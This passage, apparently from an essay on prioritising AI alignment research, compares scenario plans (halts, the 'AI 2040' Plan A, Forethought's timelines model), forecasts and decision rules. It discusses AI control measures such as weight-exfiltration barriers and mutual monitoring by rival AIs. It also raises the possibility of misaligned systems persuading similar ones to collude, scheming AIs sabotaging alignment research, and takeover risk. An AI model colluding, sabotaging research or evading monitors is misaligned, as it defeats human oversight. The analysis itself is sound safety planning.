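Barnett and Scher regard a halt as the most credible way to avoid human extinction, and most of their agenda is about it. DeWeerd's warning about scenarios that favour the analyst's own recommendation applies here, although Barnett and Scher are open about their preference.

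Alignment research would also look different in each case, even if alignment were equally hard in all of them. During a halt, researchers would have many years but no new frontier models, so they would rely on theory and on experiments with existing systems. In a national project, much of the work would be secret, so outsiders could not check it. Under light-touch regulation, a safeguard would have to be cheap enough for companies to adopt voluntarily. Under the threat of sabotage, protecting a project from theft could make rivals more nervous, because they would see less of it.

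### What ten years would buy in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, forecast a rapid and disastrous race, but it presents the new one, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people) from 2030 to 2040. Lawfare calls the group's method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would play out.

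In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, a co-author of the scenario, says the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains most fully why the scenario's authors chose about ten years, but its author helped write the scenario and is not an independent judge.

The two countries move almost all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need somewhat more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Waiting much longer than that would therefore be dangerous. The agreement might also collapse, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran soon did, and chips and algorithms might improve until somebody could train a dangerous AI on equipment that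 inspectors would not notice.

Companies keep training better AI in the early 2030s, under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most talented people while they work on alignment. That leaves only about five of the ten years for research with AI systems of that level. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

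The delay would help alignment research. AI systems at this level are probably still weak enough to control, meaning that people could prevent them from doing serious harm even if they were misaligned. Their data centres would have such slow connections to the outside that copying out a system's weights would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything these systems did. Researchers could build deliberately misaligned systems and study them safely. Companies would no longer be racing, so they would be under less pressure to adopt designs whose reasoning people cannot read.

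The delay would also give researchers time to use AI systems that they did not fully trust, under close supervision, to develop systems that they could trust more. They could then apply tens of billions of researcher-years of labour to alignment. At best, this might produce a new kind of AI, more mathematical than neural networks, that people could prove to be aligned or at least to accept correction. A ten-year theoretical project would be worth starting in this scenario.

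However, the amount of labour may matter less than it seems. In their roadmap for Plan C, Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to limit what controlled AI can achieve, because people would have to hold the systems back until they had checked the research. If that is also true in Plan A, another billion AI researchers would help very little. The delay would help mainly by giving people time to check the work, and research that makes checking faster would be more useful than research that adds to the work they have to check.

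### Objections to Plan A

The most persistent objection is that limits on data centres cannot stop ideas from spreading. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, Plan A makes the leading companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, a policy the AI Futures Project calls Total Research Transparency. One reader of the scenario expects researchers to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would make it a crime to share such advances without authorisation, and let American and Chinese researchers work in each other's laboratories.

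The plan's supporters make four replies:

- Plan A does slow algorithmic progress. Regulators steer companies towards improving AI mainly through more computing power, and companies have less reason to look for better algorithms if they must publish them.
- Restricting what researchers may publish would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether safety cases are sound.
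- If the two governments shared a secret algorithm for superintelligence, each could use it without the other knowing.
- Sudden new designs that work with far less computing power than the leading systems have been rare. A commenter in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) adds that he would worry more if somebody could explain why Plan A would put much more effort into finding them.

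The last reply is weaker than it looks, because Plan A would greatly increase the effort available to search for new designs. Billions of AI systems as capable as the best human researchers could do this work, unless regulators prevented them. As another reader noticed, a breakthrough would also do more damage than it would today, because there would be far more computing power to run it on.

One contributor to the scenario would prefer to do the reverse and let algorithms improve while governments heavily restrict the supply of chips. He thinks this "Plan A*" might provide 15 to 30 years in many worlds. Others prefer Plan S, an almost complete pause of 25 years or more, which the scenario includes as a serious alternative that might even be better than Plan A. The plans favour different alignment research, because Plan A provides many capable AI systems to study and use, while Plan S favours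 theory that people can work out without much computing power. Supporters of Plan S also hope to make people more intelligent before they return to the problem, though one author doubts that this could happen on a useful scale in less than 30 years.

Another objection is that Plan A's safety depends on many AI systems of roughly equal ability, from different companies and countries, watching one another. Plan A assumes such systems will exist, and a sympathetic reviewer was about 70% confident that they would. If one system were far ahead of the rest, the others might not understand what it was doing. Plan A's answer is that publishing algorithms helps weaker companies catch up, which is plausible. But if every company uses the same published methods, their systems may also have the same flaws, and a misaligned system may easily persuade a similar one to cooperate with it. To rely on mutual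 monitoring, researchers would need to test whether systems trained by different companies fail in different ways.

A third objection, from one reader, is that the scenario rests on an unstated assumption that American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence by about 2028. He adds that the government might take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out. A takeover would make the future look more like Barnett and Scher's national project, with less publication and probably less outside scrutiny of alignment research.

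When people hand over to AI systems at the end of the plan, they will also rely on them to answer philosophical questions, such as which experiences are bad. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one author agrees that making AI competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wishes the team had thought about this more carefully. This gap is serious because alignment researchers have no agreed way to test an AI's philosophy, as they can test its chemistry.

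In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox for 80,000 Hours, the chance that something like Plan A happens is put at 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also estimates a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen. Anyone who starts a ten-year research project because of this scenario should keep the 5–20% figure in mind.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

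Political will seems to matter greatly in Greenblatt's estimates, which put takeover risk at 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. In 2026 an advocate who works with European and international institutions used these figures to argue that the current bottleneck is political will, not research. He noted that companies do not carry out safety measures they already know about, and that many policymakers have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. He also estimated that AI governance in the United States has more than three researchers for every advocate. He disclosed that he runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy.

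Greenblatt has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, nearly triple his figure from less than a year earlier. By this estimate, the benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A is about 58%, which is smaller than before but still large.

The bigger problem is that the numbers compare two situations but do not show how much effort it takes to get from one to the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign could move five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Using Greenblatt's original figures, this would reduce the total risk by 0.05 × (45 − 7) = 1.9 percentage points. Suppose also that Plan D has a 50% chance of happening, and that the same money could fund research that lowers the risk there from 45% to 42%. The research would reduce the total risk by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, so the campaign would be better. But with Greenblatt's revised figure for Plan A, the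 campaign would reduce it by only 0.05 × (45 − 19) = 1.3 points, and the research would be better. The argument therefore needs estimates of what a campaign and a research project can achieve, which Greenblatt's figures do not provide.

Political will and research also depend on each other. Plan A is safer largely because people use the extra years for alignment research, so a long delay in which nobody learned anything would mainly postpone the danger. Research can in turn make political agreement easier. Greenblatt and Larsen want a company in Plan C to use some of its AI labour on technology for verifying international agreements and on demonstrations of risk, partly because both would make Plans A and B more likely. The advocate wants more research that demonstrates dangerous behaviour, and says he shows one such study to every policymaker he meets.

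His argument is strongest where the research already exists but nobody uses it. In Plan D, another expensive safeguard will do little good if the company has already refused to install cheaper ones. The next grant is probably better spent on advocacy, as long as the funder has reason to think the company or its regulator will listen. Where the research doesn't exist, as with reliable ways to detect scheming in very capable systems, persuading a government to require such methods would not be enough.

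### Where the sets agree

Each group varies something that the others mostly hold fixed or leave in the background.

| Set | What varies | What the authors mostly hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How hard alignment is | How much time rivals and governments allow |
| Greenblatt | Political will and lead time | How hard alignment is, which enters only through his risk estimates |
| Barnett and Scher | Which form of governance countries adopt | How hard alignment is, which they expect to be very hard |
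| AI Futures Project | Little within the main story, though it sketches alternatives such as Plan S | Wise choices by the US government |

The first two rows together show that extra time, like extra research in Shlegeris's argument, helps most when success and failure are both quite likely. Political will is therefore most valuable in Anthropic's intermediate case. If alignment is impossible, extra time is useful only if people learn that they must not build superintelligence. This dependence on the scenario is another reason not to treat Greenblatt's estimates as a fixed measure of what political will is worth.

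All four groups need reliable ways to find out whether an AI system is misaligned. Anthropic needs them to tell an optimistic case from a pessimistic one. In Plan C, a company needs them to decide whether a handoff is safe, and in *AI 2040* governments need them to decide when to end the pause. Barnett and Scher would need less of this research during a halt, but evidence of misalignment could help persuade countries to agree to one. All four also see convincing outsiders as part of the work, because in their worst cases no safeguard is good enough and the only option is to stop.

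Planners disagree most about whether AI systems should do the alignment research. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project rely on AI to do it in almost every plan, and Anthropic expects AI to help people supervise other AI. Many supporters of a halt think that an AI capable of doing the hard parts of the research would already be too dangerous to trust. For a researcher who agrees with them, the AI labour in Plan A is a danger, and the plan's only benefit is the extra years.

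## How much should each scenario count?

A planner who has derived research from several scenarios still has to divide time and money among them. The usual rule gives each scenario a weight:

weight = probability × leverage

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if the scenario comes true. Suppose a researcher could do three times as much good if powerful AI arrives in 2027 rather than 2035, but thinks 2035 is four times as likely. The later scenario then gets more weight, by four to three.

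Planners should estimate a scenario's probability and the leverage research has in it separately, because it is easy to mistake one for the other. For example, Karnofsky's claim that preparation may matter most if transformative AI comes soon is about leverage and gives no reason to expect it soon. The evidence for the two also differs, since we can check a forecast for 2027 once the year is over but can never observe how much risk a particular researcher removed.

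### How far apart the forecasts are

The shortest prominent forecasts became much shorter in November 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of anyone on the team, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

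The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

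Forecasters also predict different milestones. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder". Paul Christiano forecasts a harder milestone, superintelligence that could overthrow a government, and gives it a one in three chance within a year if nobody slows down, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

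| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | Probably 2027 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
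| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
| Superintelligence, as Christiano uses the term | AI is powerful enough to overthrow a government | One in three within a year (Christiano, November 2026) |
| AGI | AI does most economically valuable work at least as well as people | The 2030s (prediction markets) or 2047 (survey of AI researchers), both from RAND's review |

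Different definitions explain only part of the twenty-year gap in the table. The forecasts are not all about the same event, since an AI that outperforms every human AI researcher might still be unable to do many other jobs. But the AI Futures Project thinks that even top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as demanding a milestone as AGI, may well arrive before 2028.

The November forecasts also assume that nobody slows down on purpose. Suppose a planner accepts a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody does, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The probability to use in planning is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

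Track records favour the shorter forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. But when progress speeds up, whoever predicted the fastest progress will look more accurate, and 18 months is too short to test a forecast for 2047.

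The best evidence for longer timelines comes from AI in everyday use. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released the same detail, while METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

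Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the shift towards shorter timelines but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A planner could reasonably give the 2027 scenario a probability of perhaps 20% to 60%, and should repeat any calculation with both figures.

### The case for aiming at short timelines

People usually give two reasons why work does more good if powerful AI comes soon. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each additional person adds more, and the risk of an AI takeover is higher, so there is more to reduce. Christiano's lectures of November 2026 support the second reason. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

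Higher risk increases leverage only up to a point. In the formula behind Shlegeris's fourth reason, extra progress helps most when success and failure are equally likely. If the risk on short timelines were 95%, a little more work would help less than at 50%.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord made a similar argument earlier about the speed of takeoff. They argued that researchers should generally aim at fast-takeoff scenarios, because people will do much less safety work in total if takeoff is fast, so extra work has a much larger effect.

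As an invented example, suppose solving alignment takes between a thousand and a million researcher-years, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If people do T researcher-years of work in total, each additional researcher-year raises the chance of success by 1/(T × ln 1000). Another hundred researcher-years would then raise the chance by about 0.14 percentage points in a fast takeoff with a total of 10,000, and by about 0.014 points in a slow takeoff with a total of 100,000.

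The tenfold difference depends on having very little idea how hard the problem is. Someone confident that it takes between 90,000 and 110,000 researcher-years would reach the opposite conclusion, because work aimed at a fast takeoff would almost certainly fall short. When a reader asked about this, the argument's defender replied that the adjustment should be modest because none of the existing arguments about difficulty are very robust.

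### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both reasons for favouring short timelines but finds the case incomplete. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it in January as a rough note. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI R&D:

- **By the end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, mostly through better software, and takeoff is fast. The world looks much as it does now, with little use of AI outside the software industry and no binding international agreements. The AI safety community is rich because it has invested in AI companies, but it cannot usefully spend most of its money in time.
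- **By the end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China might. Today's leading companies may have fallen behind, perhaps after a slump in AI. Governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI at about today's level, and takeoff is probably slower.
- **By the end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower still, so people may be able to use a great deal of human-level AI labour while it happens.

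Some projects clearly fit one arrival date for AI better than another. Teaching high-school students about AI safety will do little by 2027, as will helping a candidate win a junior political office that might lead to a senior one. Building a strong AI safety field in China takes years, and it matters more if China may lead in AI. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon.

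Longer timelines also give the field more time to grow. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and many of the people in AI safety, has grown by about 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other institutions would also have had more time to notice the danger, so they might deal with more of it without the movement's help.

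### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Forethought distinguishes two ways of improving the long-term future. Let P be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the value of the future if people avoid one. V is on a scale where 0 is a future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If somebody's work raises P by ΔP or V by ΔV, then

takeover impact = ΔP × V

trajectory impact = ΔV × P

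Let P be the probability that people avoid a takeover and V the value of the future they would then make. Raising either one is worth more when the other is high. Work to raise V, or trajectory work, includes stopping a small group from using AI to seize power and helping societies keep track of what is true. A project that raises both P and V adds ΔP × V + ΔV × (P + ΔP), because the improvement in V also applies in the cases where the project prevented a takeover.

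The usual argument for short timelines looks only at ΔP. To compare takeover impact across the three dates, a planner also needs V for each date. Mia and Will at Forethought each estimated V by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that AI does not take over and that the conditions above it in the table hold. The table gives Mia's figure first and Will's second.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
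|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great war, ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People think well about their values and bargain well with those who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
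| Value of the future, as Forethought prints it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both found the future most valuable if AI R&D becomes fully automated in 2035. It was worth 1.29 times as much as in the 2027 scenario on Mia's figures and 1.54 times as much on Will's. The main danger on short timelines is that a few people seize power during a sudden takeoff, while on long timelines the main danger is the greater influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's.

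The table has a small error. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so on her estimates the 2035 future is worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, rather than the 93% Forethought reports.

### One point by 2035 or 1.5 points by 2027

In Forethought's example, someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for short timelines to have higher leverage.

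At exactly 1.5 points, the answer depends on whose estimates one uses. With Mia's, the work is worth 0.015 × 0.21 = 0.00315 in the 2027 scenario and 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027 in the 2035 scenario, or about 17% more in 2027. With Will's, it is worth 0.00066 in 2027 and 0.00068 in 2035, or slightly more in 2035.

This compares only leverage, because Forethought deliberately leaves probability out. Including probability changes the answer much more than switching between Mia's and Will's figures does. Suppose a planner using Mia's figures gives the 2027 scenario 20% and the 2035 scenario 40%. The weights are 0.2 × 0.00315 = 0.00063 and 0.4 × 0.0027 = 0.00108, so the planner should concentrate on 2035. With 60% for 2027 and 20% for 2035, the weights are 0.00189 and 0.00054, so 2027 counts three and a half times as much as 2035. Forecasters disagree by at least this much, so a planner who has time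 to improve only one number should probably improve the probability estimate.

The two factors are not independent either. Tom Davidson of Forethought noted in November that the recent evidence for shorter timelines is also evidence for an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI. The METR report should therefore raise a planner's probability for 2027 and change their expectations of what 2027 would be like, including how much anyone could still do.

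### Why researchers and funders get different answers

Forethought thinks work against AI takeover has the highest leverage if AI R&D becomes fully automated within two to ten years. Experienced researchers and policy experts who can start now should focus on the early end of that range, because if timelines are short, a shortage of capable people will probably be the main limit on the work. Forethought thinks they could plausibly reduce risk by more than 1.5 times as much there as elsewhere.

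Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. The field cannot usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, because building organisations and training researchers takes time. A slower takeoff might also let funders use AIs that do research at a human level, and they can add any number of those at once.

For work on trajectory, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045. A takeover is less likely on longer timelines, mainly because people will have done more to prevent it and takeoff will be slower, so P is higher. Forethought could not tell whether ΔV would be higher or lower, because people will understand the problems better by then, but those who now know the staff of leading AI companies may have little influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

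Some of this advice has already changed because the end of 2027 is closer. It was almost two years away when Forethought published the note and 13 months away by November 2026. A student who starts training in alignment research now can do almost nothing for the 2027 scenario, however likely it is. Planners therefore have to recalculate leverage for each person and each year.

### How much rests on judgement

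Mia describes several of her numbers as "illegible guesses", and Will says he is especially unsure of his figures in the fourth row. They expected longer timelines to have better futures until they did the exercise, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same model on another day, could have ranked short timelines first. They think their main contribution is the idea that V belongs in the calculation.

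Mia's results for 2045 are particularly sensitive to her view of China. She gives China a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country in that scenario, and if it does, she puts the chance that power becomes extremely concentrated at about 50%. If she thought extreme concentration no more likely under China than under the United States, for which her figure is 7%, the first entry in her 2045 column would be about 94% instead of 75%. Someone with a different view of the two governments could therefore reach a different conclusion about long timelines without disagreeing with her about AI.

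Mia's absolute values are also three to five times as high as Will's, depending on the date. This hardly matters for choosing between dates, where only the ratio counts, but it matters for choosing between kinds of work. A one-point rise in P is worth 0.01 × V, and a one-point rise in V is worth 0.01 × P. If P is 70%, a one-point rise in V is worth about three times as much as a one-point rise in P on Mia's estimate for 2027, and about sixteen times as much on Will's. The formulas do not show which rise is easier to achieve.

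*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects more generally that estimates of existential risk from AI, unlike almost every other numerical forecast that policymakers see, do not come from a validated model or method, and that the numbers make guesses look rigorous. The essay supports quantitative forecasting in general, so the objection applies to P and ΔP more than to timelines. It is a good reason not to present such estimates to a government as measurements, but a weaker reason for researchers to stop making them, because a researcher who picks a project without numbers is still guessing how much each project would help.

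### Leaving questions to later AI systems

Leverage also depends on whether somebody else will do the work later. Some AI strategy researchers argue that people should concentrate on questions that cannot wait, because there are more open questions than anyone has time for and AI will eventually provide far more capacity to answer them. Work done now on a question that nobody needs answered until then may be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems.

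They suggest that people take special responsibility for the period ending a month or two after research capacity reaches a hundred times today's level. They guess this period will last about five years, though it could be as short as 1.5 or as long as 15. During it, they would study which dangers could appear before superintelligence, which institutions will stop working as AI spreads, and how to keep early AI systems from overwhelming researchers with convincing nonsense. They would mostly postpone work on aligning superintelligence, legal systems for living alongside it, and the governance of space, but would still make a small first attempt at these questions in case they are wrong about the timing. They also assume that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations usually come before big ones.

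One reader replied that uncertainty weakens this argument considerably. Let q be the chance that later AI systems do k times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, a common assumption, then working on the question now keeps this share of its value:

share kept = (1 − q) + q/k

If q is 50% and k is 100, the share is 0.505, so the prospect of a hundredfold more work only about halves the value of starting now. If q is 90%, the share is about 0.11. Projects often differ in value by more than a factor of two, so when q is 50%, a researcher should often stay with a question that could be postponed. A funder would give that question about half as much money as an equally important one that could not wait, or about a tenth as much if q is 90%.

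The reader also thought a q above 90% was hard to justify. The people who need the answer may have no access to the best AI, or they may need it early to persuade others. AI might also become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy.

The argument's defenders accepted the arithmetic but thought q could often exceed 90%, because some tasks will become extremely easy once AI is far more capable. They suggested that someone before the industrial revolution could have predicted that people would have much more capacity for thinking about space before anybody went to the Moon. They added that a person who works on a postponable question is in effect working for the worlds in which AI help doesn't arrive, and should plan explicitly for them. Another option is to make the help more likely to arrive.

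Other readers pointed out limits to the argument. AI could enormously speed up strategy work, which is almost entirely thinking, but a system for detecting new diseases needs equipment and organisations that take time to build. Doing some of the work now also teaches people what good work looks like, just as knowing how to do a job makes it easier to hire someone for it.

### Can AI do alignment research safely?

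For alignment research, q depends on whether AI systems can do the work and whether people can trust the results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes that people have a real chance of automating this research safely but could fail in many ways.

Carlsmith sees evaluation as the main obstacle. AI research is useful only if people, or systems they trust, can tell good work from bad. This is easier for empirical alignment research, where experiments can be repeated, than for conceptual research, such as deciding what should count as deception. A scheming AI could also produce flawed work on purpose. Even if automation is possible, it may come too late, after AI systems have sped up the research that makes AI more capable. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, which records a talk he gave at Anthropic, Carlsmith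 also asks whether people can get enough of the research done once they can automate it safely.

One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suspected that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue, or later by world production of chips and electricity, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment research depends on human judgement that may be faulty, and one failure could be permanent. The reader thought this difference might remain however much effort went into removing it.

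In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that removing scheming would not solve the problem of evaluation either. Honest research agents could still produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, they write, because much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers might then release a misaligned system even though nobody intended to deceive them.

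The value of q therefore varies within alignment research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct work to make a particular system more aligned. He expects AI agents to become good at designing and running experiments, since the same abilities will let them do capabilities research. But he counts the design of tests and measurements, often the hardest part of an empirical project, as conceptual research.

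Suppose q is 90% for running experiments and 50% for working out what to measure. By the formula above, working out what to measure keeps about four and a half times as much of its value as running experiments does. A human researcher who is equally good at both should focus on what to measure, provided the experiments can wait until AI systems can run them.

A planner also needs a separate q for each scenario. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, people have little time to use controlled AI labour before superintelligence arrives, so they cannot count on it to answer conceptual questions. With a slower takeoff in 2035 or 2045, they might have years of such labour. A question that is urgent on short timelines can therefore be safe to postpone on longer ones.

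## How is a research direction tested across scenarios?

Forecasters disagree so widely about timelines that planners need a way to compare alignment research directions, such as interpretability or scalable oversight, without first agreeing on how likely each scenario is. The comparison starts with a table that has a row for each direction and a column for each scenario, with each cell containing the direction's leverage in that scenario. The table doesn't include probabilities, so two people who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive can still fill it in together.

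### Three ways to read the table

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder can pay for one team and scores how much good the team would do on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Direction | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick mitigations | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Theory | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Evaluation methods | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Most quick mitigations, which are safeguards that developers can add to today's systems, will be obsolete if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive. Theoretical work is useful only once it is finished. Evaluation methods, which test whether a system is dangerous or misaligned, are useful early and lose only part of their value as systems change.

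The usual approach is to choose the direction with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying each score by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. Suppose the funder gives short, medium and long timelines probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Quick mitigations then score 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.7, just ahead of evaluation methods at 5.6. With probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, theory scores highest at 5.4, and evaluation methods are second again at 5.0.

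Evaluation methods don't have the highest expected value under either forecast, but they would under some forecasts between the two. If the probability of medium timelines stays at 30%, evaluation methods rank first whenever the probability of short timelines is between about 24% and 48%. Two funders who held these two forecasts and agreed to average them would choose evaluation methods, although neither would do so alone.

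The funder could also ignore the probabilities and choose the direction with the smallest maximum regret. A direction's regret in a scenario is the best score any direction gets there minus its own score. The best scores in the three scenarios are 8, 6 and 9, so quick mitigations have regrets of 0, 1 and 8, theory has 8, 3 and 0, and evaluation methods have 2, 0 and 5. The funder would therefore choose evaluation methods, whose maximum regret is 5, compared with 8 for each of the others.

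A third approach is to set a minimum score and prefer the direction that reaches it in the most scenarios. Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough result "satisficing". If the minimum is 4, evaluation methods reach it in all three scenarios.

| Direction | Expected value at 50/30/20 | Expected value at 20/30/50 | Maximum regret | Scenarios scoring at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick mitigations | 5.7 | 3.6 | 8 | 2 |
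| Theory | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8 | 1 |
| Evaluation methods | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5 | 3 |

### How each reading can mislead

Expected value is the right guide if the probabilities are reliable, but the funder's choice here depends on a difference of 0.1.

Regret depends on which directions are in the table. Suppose somebody adds a fourth direction that scores 15 in short timelines and 0 otherwise. The best score in short timelines is now 15, so the maximum regret of evaluation methods rises to 9, while that of quick mitigations stays at 8. The funder would switch to quick mitigations because of the new direction, even though they would not choose that direction under the regret rule, since its maximum regret is 9.

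Minimising regret differs from preparing for the worst case. The worst-case rule, *max-min*, chooses the direction whose lowest score is highest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that combine the economy and the climate, describes the results of max-min as often too conservative. Suppose the funder adds a nearly hopeless scenario in which quick mitigations score 1 and the other directions score 0. Under max-min, the funder would choose quick mitigations because of that one point. Evaluation methods would still win under minimax regret, because losing one point in that scenario causes little regret.

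The result of satisficing depends on the passing score the funder chooses and how they divide the future into scenarios. If the passing score is 7, evaluation methods never pass, while quick mitigations and theory tie with one scenario each. If the funder then splits long timelines into "the 2040s" and "later", with the same scores in both, theory passes in two of the four scenarios and wins, even though nothing about the world has changed.

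### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for comparing choices across far more scenarios than anyone could put in a table by hand. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed it at RAND for what they call deep uncertainty. This means that the people making a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. All three are true of planning alignment research. The method has roughly six steps:

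1. List the actions available, the uncertainties outside the planner's control, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them. For alignment research, the actions might be ways of dividing a budget, and the uncertainties would include timelines and takeoff speed.
2. Use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible ones than leave out one that turns out to matter.
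3. Calculate the regret of each strategy in each scenario, under each measure of success, and look for a strategy whose regret is small in most of them.
4. Search for scenarios in which that strategy does badly. The computer is useful here because people tend to overlook counterexamples to plans they like.
5. Revise the strategy and test it again.
6. Describe the scenarios in which the final strategy still fails, so that the decision-makers know what they are betting on.

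The revision in the fifth step often makes the strategy adaptive, which means deciding in advance how to change course as evidence arrives. Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They found that no fixed near-term policy was robust, whether it meant staying the course, speeding up slightly or making a crash effort. Their final strategy set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless the cost became too high. They then asked RAND colleagues to invent surprises and tested the strategy against those. They meant the study to demonstrate the method and made no policy recommendations.

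The funder in the example could do something similar by paying for evaluation methods now and moving the team to theory if timelines turn out to be long. If this plan scored 6, 5 and 7, its expected value would be 5.9 and 6.2 under the two forecasts, higher than that of any fixed choice, and its maximum regret would be only 2. Those scores assume that the funder learns about the timelines early enough and that the team can change fields, which is hard after years of specializing in evaluation.

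Knowing the conditions under which a ranking of strategies changes may be more useful than the ranking itself. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), a philosophical study of the method, describes an analysis that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for efficient technology, and both together. The analysts used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the possible futures, then found the five uncertainties that mattered most to the decision. Taxes and subsidies together could do better than taxes alone if people's preferences differed and if the technologies either became cheaper at scale or users learned something from them. A policymaker who doubts the ranking can investigate those conditions.

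### Has anyone applied it to AI?

Climate researchers still use these ideas. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks policies by their largest regret across 100 versions of a climate and economy model, and the most robust policy cuts emissions faster.

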